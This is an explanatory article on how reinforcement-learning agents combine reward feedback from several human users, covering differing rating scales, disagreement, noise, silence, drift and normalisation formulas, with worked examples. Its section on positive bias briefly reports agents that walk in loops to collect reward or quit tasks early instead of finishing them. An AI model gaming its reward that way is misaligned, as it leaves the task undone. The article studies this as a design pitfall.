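# Combining reward feedback from many users: differing scales, disagreement and consensus

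## How an agent learns from rewards given by several people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, for how well it did, and changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards. In the textbook case, a programmer writes the formula for the reward in advance. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a formula, so people supply the feedback instead, by pressing a button, giving stars or picking the better of two results. These people are the agent's users, also known in research papers as trainers, teachers, annotators or labellers.

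Learning from rewards is simpler when they all come from one user with steady tastes. But some agents receive feedback from several people at once, such as a home-entertainment system that serves a whole household, Christian Shelton's example in 2000, or a language model that many raters help to train. The agent still has to settle on one way of behaving, so it needs a rule for combining everyone's feedback. The choice of rule determines how much each person's wishes count.

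### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action, the situation changes, and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example. The robot's situation is what its cameras and sensors register, and an action might be to put a cup on a shelf. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the case of language models, where the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a response.

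An action can earn little now and a lot later, so the agent aims at the return, the reward that it collects over time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 make a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The best policy has the highest average return over chance events.

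When a person supplies the rewards, somebody has to decide which number each signal stands for. The thesis *Learning from human-generated reward* describes "interactive shaping", in which a trainer watches the agent and gives signals, and software maps the signals to numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) points out that it is hard to say what reward a signal such as "yes, it is correct" corresponds to.

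People can rate only a small fraction of what an agent might do. Many systems therefore fit a reward model, a function that predicts scores for unrated behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternating phases. The agent first asks for feedback on samples of behaviour and fits the reward model to the answers. It then trains its policy on the model's predictions, without anyone having to watch.

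### Learning from comparisons

Feedback need not come as numbers. A user can look at two pieces of behaviour, x and y, and pick the better one. The usual way to get from such comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each piece of behaviour has a hidden score R and the chance that a user picks x is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y) − R(x))).

If x and y have equal scores, users are equally likely to pick either. If x's score is 1 higher, users pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, about 95%. To fit the scores, the software searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula. If users pick x in 73 of 100 comparisons with y, x's fitted score is about 1 higher.

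The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scale of the scores reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much they care. A user who mildly but reliably prefers x gets the same wide gap in scores as a user who is passionate about it.

### Three users and a sum

Suppose an agent can take action A, B or C in some situation, and three users have rated all three actions. Ana uses large numbers, and Ben rates between −1 and 1. Cho rated each action several times in stars, so the table lists Cho's averages.

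| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +100 | +90 | −100 |
| Ben | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cho (average stars) | 3 | 4.1 | 5 |
| **Raw sum** | **102** | **94.2** | **−94** |

Action A has the highest sum, although two of the three users rank it last. Ben and Cho each rate B above A by 1.1 points, a combined 2.2 points, while Ana rates A above B by 10. That difference may be small to Ana, since it is a twentieth of the range she uses, but it outweighs the other two combined. A wins because Ana uses large numbers. If the ratings are rescaled before they are added, a different action wins.

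Ana's numbers have several possible explanations, and the table would look the same under each. She may simply write "good" as +100, she may feel more strongly than the others, or she may want to get her way. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) gives an example of the last from online rating systems, where users may post extreme ratings to move the overall score towards their own view.

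### Different scales, disagreement and noise

Adding 4 to each of Ben's ratings gives Cho's row, so the two differ only in offset, the constant that a user adds to every reward. Ana differs from both in slope as well as offset. Slope is the factor by which a user stretches the differences between rewards. Offset and slope make up the problem of scale, which can arise even between users who want the same thing.

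Ana and Ben also disagree about A and C. She prefers A, and he prefers C. Multiplying her ratings by any positive number, or adding any constant to them, doesn't remove this conflict. Users disagree when they want different behaviour in the same situation, even if each of them reports without error.

Noise is variation in feedback around a judgment that the users share. It occurs when people misclick, get tired, or miss what the agent did. More feedback reduces the effect of noise because errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average. But it doesn't resolve disagreement, so a thousand more ratings from Ana and Ben would only make it clearer that they want different things.

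Some methods assume that people give noisy feedback about a single true reward, while others assume that their rewards differ. The 2021 work on trainers with diverse skills takes the first approach, working out what is correct from feedback that may be rare and inaccurate. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) take the second, and contrast it with earlier work by Noothigattu and colleagues, who treated each person's reward function as a noisy copy of a single true one. Halpern and colleagues find that the standard training of language models also makes the first assumption, since it treats raters as interchangeable and conflicts between them as errors about a common truth. That has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. For matters of taste, however, Metz and colleagues remark in a footnote that a true reward function may not exist.

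Pooled data often doesn't show whether users disagree with each other or answer inconsistently. Suppose that 60 of 100 users pick x over y. Every user might lean slightly towards x and have a 60% chance of picking it each time, or 60 users might always want x and 40 never want it. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap between x and y, about 0.41, in both cases. Asking each user again would help, because users with fixed preferences would all repeat their first answer, while only about 52% of inconsistent users would do so if their errors are independent.

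### What a rating can mean

Whether it makes sense to add ratings depends on their type of scale. The standard terms for these types come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguishes scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts. If Ben's rewards are ordinal, his −1, 0.1 and 1 could be replaced by 1, 2 and 1,000. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit without losing information. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only the unit can be changed without losing information.

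An agent needs more than each user's ranking, because policies can be random. Ben ranks C first, then B, then A, but this ranking doesn't show whether he would prefer a policy that always takes B or one that tosses a coin between A and C. If the differences between his numbers are meaningful, he would prefer B, which gets 0.1, to the coin toss, which averages 0. Any agent that maximises an average return relies on such differences, which users may never have intended. Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though he conceded that the practice often leads to fruitful results. Cho's 4.1 is such a mean, and computing it assumes that the step from three stars to four is as big as the step from four to five.

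A true zero would separate good ratings from bad ones. If Ben's zero does this, he finds B just about acceptable. Cho's star scale has no such point, so three stars from Cho could be faint praise or a complaint.

With one user, the agent can mostly ignore offset and slope, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which policy is best for that user. The exception is a task that the agent can end early. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and a user who habitually scores everything low could teach an agent to do the same.

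### Measuring one user against another

Adding Ana's ratings to Ben's requires a further assumption, called interpersonal comparability, that one user's reward levels or differences can be measured against another's. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Choice Theory* defines each possible assumption by the rescalings that would leave the information intact. An older edition of the entry pairs these assumptions with rules they make possible.

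| What is comparable between users | Harmless changes to the numbers | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though each user's own differences have meaning | Own slope and own offset for each user | No sum across users |
| Differences | One slope for everybody, own offset for each | Highest sum |
| Levels | The same order-preserving change for everybody | Best result for the worst-off user |
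| Zero points | Own order-preserving change for each, with zero fixed | Fewest users below zero |

As shown in the second row, Cho's extra 4 points did no damage in the example because they raise the totals of A, B and C equally, without changing the ranking. Differences in slope, however, can change the ranking. Adding the raw ratings treats Ana's loss of 200 points in going from A to C as a hundred times as large as Ben's gain of 2.

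Refusing to compare users at all also causes a problem, because with more than two options, no rule can then meet five modest-sounding conditions together. This follows from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which Amartya Sen extended to numerical welfare. The rule should accept any combination of individual numbers, rank all the options consistently, rank one option above another when everyone strictly prefers it, compare two options using only the numbers for those two, and let no single user dictate the result. Some rules meet all five conditions once levels, differences or zero points are comparable between users.

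People's choices don't show how to compare their rewards. As Alamdari and colleagues note, doubling a user's rewards leaves that user's best policy unchanged but may change the best policy for the group's sum. A designer could set a common scale by treating everyone's best attainable outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises an objection that it traces to Daniel Hausman: a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would then count as equally well off when each gets their wish, which is not obviously fair. Choosing a common scale is therefore partly a moral decision that more data will not settle.

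### Where the feedback can be combined

Halpern and colleagues describe training as a pipeline from people's judgments to a learned objective and then to a policy. A designer can combine the users' feedback at any of these stages.

The earliest point at which to combine users' feedback is before any learning. In the example, the agent would receive 102, 94.2 and −94 as though one person had sent them. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) does this with comparisons, merging many users' labels into one set and fitting a reward model to it. The agent then needs only one reward model, and the pooled labels can cover more than any single user had time to label. But the merged labels no longer show who wanted what, so anything the merging step treats as error is permanently lost.

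Alternatively, the agent can fit a separate reward model for each user and combine the models. It can then estimate how a user would rate an action they haven't rated, and the result depends less on which users happened to give feedback. The 2024 work on heterogeneous feedback identifies two difficulties: one user may provide too little data for an accurate model, and someone still has to choose how to combine the models.

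The last option is to combine feedback at the level of policies. Ana's favourite policy here is to take A every time, while Ben's and Cho's is to take C. Differences in how users scale their rewards don't matter, because rescaling does not change a favourite. But an agent that looks only at favourites ignores B, which is everybody's second choice. Alamdari and colleagues keep such information by letting each user rank all policies. Ranking them one by one is infeasible, since three actions in each of 20 situations give about 3.5 billion policies even without randomness. They instead treat policies as points in a geometric space and replace a policy's rank with the share of the space's volume that the user likes less than that policy.

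If an agent simply sums the users' rewards and has complete and accurate ratings, it makes no difference in principle whether it adds the rewards together at each step and then totals them over time, or totals each user's rewards first and then adds the totals. The order can matter under other rules, such as maximising the return, or total reward, of the worse-off person. Suppose two people share a television for two evenings, and each gets a reward of 1 when their own programme is on and 0 otherwise. If they take turns, each has a return of 1. If one person's programme is shown on both evenings, the other person has a return of 0. An agent that maximises the lower return will therefore choose turn-taking. An agent that records only the lower of the two rewards each evening will record 0 on both evenings under either policy, so it has no reason to prefer taking turns.

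## How people differ in the rewards they give

If users differ only in offset and slope, a designer can correct for this by choosing a constant b and a positive factor a once for each user, then replacing every reward r from that user with (r − b) / a. Studies of human teachers have also found differences that this formula does not fully correct.

| Kind of difference | Example | Can a fixed rescaling per user undo it? |
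|---|---|---|
| Offset | One user rates a good and a bad action 5 and 3, another 4 and 2 | Yes, but in tasks that can end, the choice of b affects what the agent learns |
| Slope | One user gives +10 and −10, another +1 and −1 | Yes, if the user stretches all differences equally |
| Frequency | One user responds to every action, another to one in ten | Only if the user skips actions at random |
| Meaning of silence | One user is silent when satisfied, another when dissatisfied | Only if the user is consistent and the software rescales silent steps too |
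| Drift | A user praises an action early in training and punishes it later | No |

### Mostly positive rewards

Early systems fed people's rewards into standard learning algorithms as if they came from a programmer's formula. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether people give rewards the way such a formula would. They asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Participants could not control the robot, but they could use the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time.

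On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so its success at baking doesn't explain the imbalance. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. They may also have stopped giving negative rewards because the robot did not visibly react to them.

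A positive bias can stop an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a user gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away from it. An agent that walks back and forth then earns 0.5 per round trip. If the task ends at the goal and the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones, it earns more by continuing to walk back and forth than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. In their earlier experiment, people trained a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares, and 66.7% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit. Knox and Stone also found that six previous projects had all used unusually short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards, and suspected that positive bias was the reason.

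Subtracting 0.5 from every reward in the example would turn the gain from each round trip into a loss of 0.5. But subtracting too much would again lead agents to quit early to avoid negative rewards. Knox and Stone built a version of the grid with a pit closer to the start than the water is, where an agent given only negative rewards would learn to head for the pit.

The reason is that adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of a run of T steps by

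c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹),

so longer runs gain more from a positive c. If the task never ends, every policy gains the same amount, c / (1 − γ), and the ranking of policies stays the same. Knox and Stone therefore sent the robot back to the start each time it found the water, so that success no longer cut off future rewards. They recruited 25 people for each of five values of γ and kept the data of 20 to 23 per group. Trainers could now teach even a far-sighted agent, with γ = 0.99, which Knox and Stone believed nobody had done before.

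The change helped less when the agent mostly updated its estimates for nearby squares, a common shortcut in larger tasks. In a second experiment, these agents needed 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for agents that updated all squares equally. The two groups had 19 and 22 trainers. Knox and Stone think this happened because squares far from the agent kept their starting value of zero, so positive rewards made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones.

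People also differ in how high or low they tend to score. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation for Nigerian languages, annotators scored translations from 0 to 100. They agreed on which type of system was better but varied widely in the score they considered acceptable. A fixed rescaling works best for this kind of difference.

### How strongly and how often people respond

Slope depends partly on the controls. Knox and Stone's participants had one key worth +1 and another worth −1, so pressing a key rapidly gave a stronger signal than pressing it once. When people give feedback in words, slope also depends on the numbers the designer assigns to them. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, ask whether "ok" and "good" should be worth +1 and +3, or +1 and +17. Any such choice is likely to be arbitrary, and they recommend treating feedback as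 categories instead of numbers.

How often users give rewards also affects their influence. If the software adds up all rewards, a user who responds ten times as often counts ten times as much. Multiplying the less frequent user's rewards by ten would balance the totals if that user skips actions at random, but it would also multiply any errors by ten. It would not help if the user responds only to surprising behaviour, because the rewards would still contain no information about that user's view of ordinary behaviour.

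People can give feedback more or less often as training goes on. Sophie's trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall, and concluded from interviews that people gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was working. In other studies, trainers gave less feedback over time, and declining feedback was also a problem for the chat-room agent Cobot. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), one chatbot user reported seldom giving feedback, and others found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer.

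### What silence means

When a user does nothing, software often records a zero. Loftin and colleagues showed that this zero can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the user. Their participants trained a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of the screen, and could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each training session by whether the user responded to more than half of the right moves, and to more than half of the wrong ones.

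| User's strategy | What silence suggests | Sessions in studies 1 and 2 | Sessions in study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards right moves, punishes wrong ones | Little | 93 | 446 |
| Rewards right moves, ignores wrong ones | The move was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Ignores right moves, punishes wrong ones | The move was right | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | Little | 3 | 10 |

The first two studies had 105 users, some recruited from dog-training communities, where training by reward alone is common. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use that strategy. The third study's results look very different, probably because its 211 users came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Showing a robot instead of a dog did not significantly change the mix of strategies.

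Loftin and colleagues describe each user with three numbers. The user misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after a move that seems wrong with probability μ₋. This gives

P(silence after a right move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence after a wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose a user ignores 10% of the moves that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong. If ε is 0.085, the average estimate from the first two studies, the user ignores 17% of the moves that are right and 83% of those that are wrong. If right and wrong moves are equally common, a move this user ignores has an 83% chance of being wrong, while a move ignored by a user with the opposite habits has an 83% chance of being right.

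A fixed offset can correct for this if the user is consistent. If a user sends either +1 or nothing, subtracting 0.5 from the reward at every step turns approval into +0.5 and silence into −0.5. Adding 0.5 makes the same correction for a user who sends either −1 or nothing. The offset must also apply to steps where the user sends nothing. If the software subtracts the average of only the rewards the first user sent, every +1 becomes zero and the feedback is lost.

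Even then, the software may confuse a user who stays silent as a form of feedback with one who has looked away. In the first study, users also ended about 15% of sessions with a different strategy from the one they started with.

### Standards that change during training

A user's view of an action can depend on how the agent has behaved so far. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third it took the same passable detour for every group, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

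The first step of that detour received an average of +9.8 from people who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had seen passable behaviour, and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour. Only the first group differed reliably from the others. Ratings varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations above 20. The paper does not state how many people took part.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people reward improvement over what the agent usually does. The standard measure of this is the advantage,

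A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the agent's expected return in situation s under its current policy, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of +5 while the agent habitually takes the worst action, and −5 once the agent has learned the best one. Over the same period, the advantage of the best action falls from 10 to 0, which would explain why some trainers stop giving feedback as the agent improves. The theory fits the dog experiment only loosely, though, since a dog that keeps behaving passably should score about 0, well above the −18.3 it received.

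Adding a fixed offset to both +5 and −5 cannot make them equal. MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a physical robot that changes in the strength of feedback also cause problems. The robot ran TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's rewards and picks the action with the highest prediction. They sent it many rapid rewards for standing still in front of a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stood still, and the trainer sent a single reward. The robot then drove forward, because the small reward had lowered TAMER's high prediction for standing still.

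*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) also reports drift, in feedback from 50 people who watched agents play three video games for five or ten minutes each. The same person often gave very different scores to near-identical clips from different moments. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and expect results later. However, the clips contain only three frames, so some of the differences may reflect what the agent had done just before. Ji and Chen assume that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, and compare scores only within such windows. Agents trained without this restriction performed worse.

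Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, had already argued, without new data, that models of feedback should account for changes over time and differences between people and settings. The field still accepts the older findings. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes human feedback as dependent on the agent's policy and distinct from an ordinary reward.

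### Rewards for future actions

People sometimes use rewards to tell an agent what to do next. Trainers of the robot Sophie could click on an object to attach a reward to it. Their instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. Since an empty bowl on the shelf isn't an achievement, Thomaz and colleagues concluded that participants wanted the robot to pick it up. The algorithm ignored which object they clicked and treated the reward like any other, as feedback on what the robot had already done.

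Rescaling cannot fix this, because the agent has attached the reward to the wrong action. Many participants eventually noticed that clicking on objects had no special effect and stopped doing it.

### Answers without a stable preference

Rescaling assumes that each rating reflects a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the ratings developers use to train language models often do not. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people often gave almost unrelated answers to the same political questions months apart. Some answers are "non-attitudes", which people give without having an opinion. Others are "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

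Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in the rating process and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because they selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended on whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, which helps explain why greetings were classified as non-attitudes.

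In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. For pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Leaving out inconsistent annotators also reversed the majority's judgment of whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic bias that ordinary noise models don't capture. Noise might still explain part of the gap, because random answers average near the middle of the scale, which lowers the average scores of requests that careful annotators rate near the top. Whether filtering out inconsistent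 annotators produces better reward models is still an open question.

Comparisons can be unstable too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally found one answer much better and 58.6% when they had found it slightly better. Leaving ties aside, people who independently picked their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but it suggests that mild preferences are less reliable than strong ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators do not notice when researchers swap their stated preferences, and that the standard measures of reward models do not reveal the resulting errors.

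Rescaling can make unstable answers more influential. If one user answers at random between 45 and 55 and another uses the full scale to express firm views, giving both the same spread magnifies the random answers. Repeating questions could identify users who answer at random, but it would not show that two people understand a question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both give consistent ratings while rating different things.

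## Rescaling each user's rewards

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cho, action A had the highest sum because Ana uses large numbers. The usual remedy is to put everyone's ratings on a common scale before adding them. Several standard formulas do this and can produce different winners from the same ratings. Each one makes some feature of the ratings, such as the average or the range, the same for every user and ignores some other features.

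Ignoring the scale of each user's rewards is only safe if the scale carries no information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people who want the same item, one valuing it at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, but a rule that ignores scale would treat them as if both valued it at $50. Star ratings have no common unit like dollars, so the case for rescaling them is stronger.

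### The formulas

In the table, n is the number of actions a user has rated, r is one of the user's ratings, m is the average of those ratings, and s is their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from m).

| Method | New value | Changes to a user's scale that it cancels | What it makes equal between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | r − m | Offset | The average |
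| Range scaling | (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Offset and slope | The lowest and highest values, now 0 and 1 |
| Z-score | (r − m) / s | Offset and slope | The average and the standard deviation |
| Rank | (number of actions the user rates lower) / (n − 1) | Any change that keeps the order | The whole set of values, if there are no ties |
| Sign | +1, 0 or −1 | Any change that keeps the order and the zero point | The size of every approval and every objection |

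Mean-centring turns both Ben's and Cho's ratings into −1.03, 0.07 and 0.97. Ana's become 70, 60 and −130, so they still far outweigh Ben's and Cho's.

Range scaling and z-scores also cancel slope. If a user replaces every rating r with ar + b, where a is positive, b cancels and a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each fraction, so the rescaled rating stays the same.

Replacing rewards with ranks also removes uneven stretching, such as a user's habit of rating everything acceptable between four and five stars. But it discards all information about how strongly a user prefers one option to another, so Ana's 10-point gap between A and B becomes as large as her 190-point gap between B and C.

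The sign of a rating shows only whether it is above or below zero. Cho's star ratings are all above zero, so they all count as approval and have no influence on the result unless the designer first chooses a dividing line between approval and disapproval. The mostly positive rewards that people gave the robot Sophie would cause the same problem.

### Different formulas, different winners

Range scaling and z-scores cancel the same differences in scale, yet they choose different actions in the example.

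| | Range: A | Range: B | Range: C | Z-score: A | Z-score: B | Z-score: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.65 | −1.41 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | −1.26 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Cho | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | −1.26 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **2.05** | **2** | **−1.77** | **0.82** | **0.95** |

Under range scaling, Ana loses 0.95 if C is chosen instead of B, while Ben and Cho gain 0.45 each, so B wins narrowly. Z-scores divide by the standard deviation instead of the range. Ana's standard deviation is 46% of her range, because two of her ratings are close together at one end. Ben's and Cho's are 41% of theirs, because their ratings are more evenly spread. Switching to z-scores therefore enlarges Ben's and Cho's gains slightly more than Ana's loss, and C wins.

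Using ranks also selects C, with a total of 2 against 1.5 for B and 1 for A. Using signs selects B, the only action that all three users rate above zero. Mean-centring still selects A. The ratings don't show which of these results is right.

### An extra action can change the winner

Suppose the agent gains a fourth action, D, which Ana rates −300, Ben 0.1 and Cho 4.1. Nobody prefers D to B, since Ben and Cho rate the two equally and Ana much prefers B. But adding D doubles Ana's range from 200 to 400, which halves the differences between her scaled ratings of the other three actions.

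| Range-scaled | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Cho | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **2.075** | **2.5** | **1.1** |

C now beats B, although D is not chosen and nobody has changed their mind about the other actions. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow pointed out this sensitivity in 1951.

It is not obviously a flaw, because D also adds information. Before D appeared, C was Ana's worst option, but now it looks mild by comparison. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend using such information with an example from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Four of them each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y, so they prefer x. The fifth child dies under x and lives under y. A count of preferences between x and y favours x. Asking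 how each of the four would rate an outcome in which they themselves die shows how little the extra toy matters.

Range scaling at least leaves the values of the old options unchanged when an added option falls within every user's existing range. Peitler and Schlag call such an option comparable, meaning that every user finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the old options. D meets this condition for Ben and Cho but not for Ana, who likes it less than any of the old options.

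With z-scores, repeating an action in the list can change which action wins. If the list contains action A twice, with the same ratings both times, the z-score totals become 1.27 for B and 1.19 for C, so B wins instead of C. The copy doesn't change the range-scaled totals. A learning agent repeats some actions far more often than others, so if the software computes z-scores from all the feedback it has received, how often the agent repeats each action affects how much weight each user gets.

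Every formula has at least one of these problems. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that if a normalisation never picks an option when another is better for everyone, and no single user dictates the result, then irrelevant options can change the result and users can sometimes gain by lying.

### Few ratings and weak preferences

A user's lowest and highest ratings are easy to compute but unreliable when the user has given few ratings. A user who has rated only two actions, and rated them differently, always gets 0 and 1 from range scaling, and −1 and +1 from z-scores, whatever the original numbers were. The range tends to widen with more ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, five of them span about 2.3 standard deviations on average and a hundred span about 5. Range scaling therefore stretches the differences between ratings about twice as much for someone who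 has given five ratings as for someone with the same habits who has given a hundred. A single misclick can also set the range permanently.

Rescaling also gives a nearly indifferent user as much influence as someone with strong feelings. For example, ratings of 3, 3.01 and 3.02 for A, B and C become 0, 0.5 and 1. When a user's ratings are all equal, both formulas would divide by zero. Peitler and Schlag assign such a user 0 for every option, which gives the user no influence on the choice. The slightest difference between ratings then takes a user from no influence to full influence. A designer can prevent this jump by setting a minimum for the divisor, for instance by treating any range below one star as one star. But that assumes a star is worth about the same to everyone, which rescaling was meant to avoid.

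Users may also have seen different behaviour. Suppose one user watches an agent early in training and rates three attempts 1, 2 and 3 out of 10. Another watches it later and rates three attempts 8, 9 and 10. The users may have identical standards, but range scaling and z-scores give both sets of ratings the same three values. The software then treats the best early attempt as equal to the best later one. Avoiding this mistake requires some behaviour that both users have rated.

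### Calibrating users against each other

Joint calibration uses these shared items to estimate everyone's scale at once. It assumes that each item i has a single quality qᵢ, and that user u's rating of it is

rᵤᵢ = aᵤqᵢ + bᵤ + εᵤᵢ,

where aᵤ is the user's slope, bᵤ the offset and εᵤᵢ noise. The software searches for the slopes, offsets and qualities that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Doubling every quality and halving every slope would give the same predictions, so the designer has to fix the units, for example by giving one user a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

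Suppose the first user rates two clips 0 and 1. A second user rates the same clips 20 and 70, and a third clip 95. Without noise, the second user's slope must be 50 and the offset 20, so the third clip has a quality of (95 − 20) / 50 = 1.5 on the first user's scale, higher than either clip the first user rated. Errors in the shared ratings affect all the other estimates, though. If the first user had given the second clip 0.5 instead of 1, the estimated slope would have been 100. More shared clips make the estimate less sensitive to such errors.

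*Solidago* (2022), a system for combining scores from many people, also estimates the relative scale of two users from their score differences on the same pairs of items. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) uses a simpler method for ratings of speech quality. It compares each of a rater's scores with the average score the other raters gave the same recording. It treats the average gap as the rater's offset and subtracts it from their scores. A second version fits a line, which can also correct for raters who use only a small part of the scale or favour its extremes. Both versions need many raters per recording, because the other raters' offsets also affect their average.

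Peer review has the same problem, since reviewers differ in how harshly they score papers. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, sort earlier corrections into those that fit only an offset for each reviewer and those that also fit a slope. They then ask what the scores can still reveal if the distortion may take any form, which bears on whether rankings are safer than ratings. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) likewise argues that linear assumptions are often too strong to apply widely.

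A straight line cannot describe a user for whom the step from four to five stars is larger than the step from three to four. The ordered logit model can. It places cutpoints ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on along the reward scale, at any spacing, and gives the chance of k stars for behaviour with reward R as

P(k stars) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R), with F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The star rating that covers the widest range of quality has the widest gap between its cutpoints. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to combine ratings with comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, treating them all as evidence about one shared reward. The method combines types of feedback rather than feedback from different users, but giving each user separate cutpoints would extend the model to people with different scales.

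All of these models assume that users agree about quality, and they give wrong results when users disagree. If Ben's ratings stand in for quality, the line that best fits Ana's ratings has a slope of about −97. Software that allows negative slopes would reverse her scale and count her as a supporter of C, while software that forbids them would set her slope to zero and treat her preferences as noise. Joint calibration suits people who are measuring the same thing, such as the clarity of a recording, but not a household choosing what to watch.

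### The case for range scaling

When users do disagree, the choice of formula needs a moral argument. Economists use the name "relative utilitarianism" for scaling each person's rewards to the same range and then adding them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over lotteries. They mainly dropped the requirement that a group's preferences ignore how strongly people feel.

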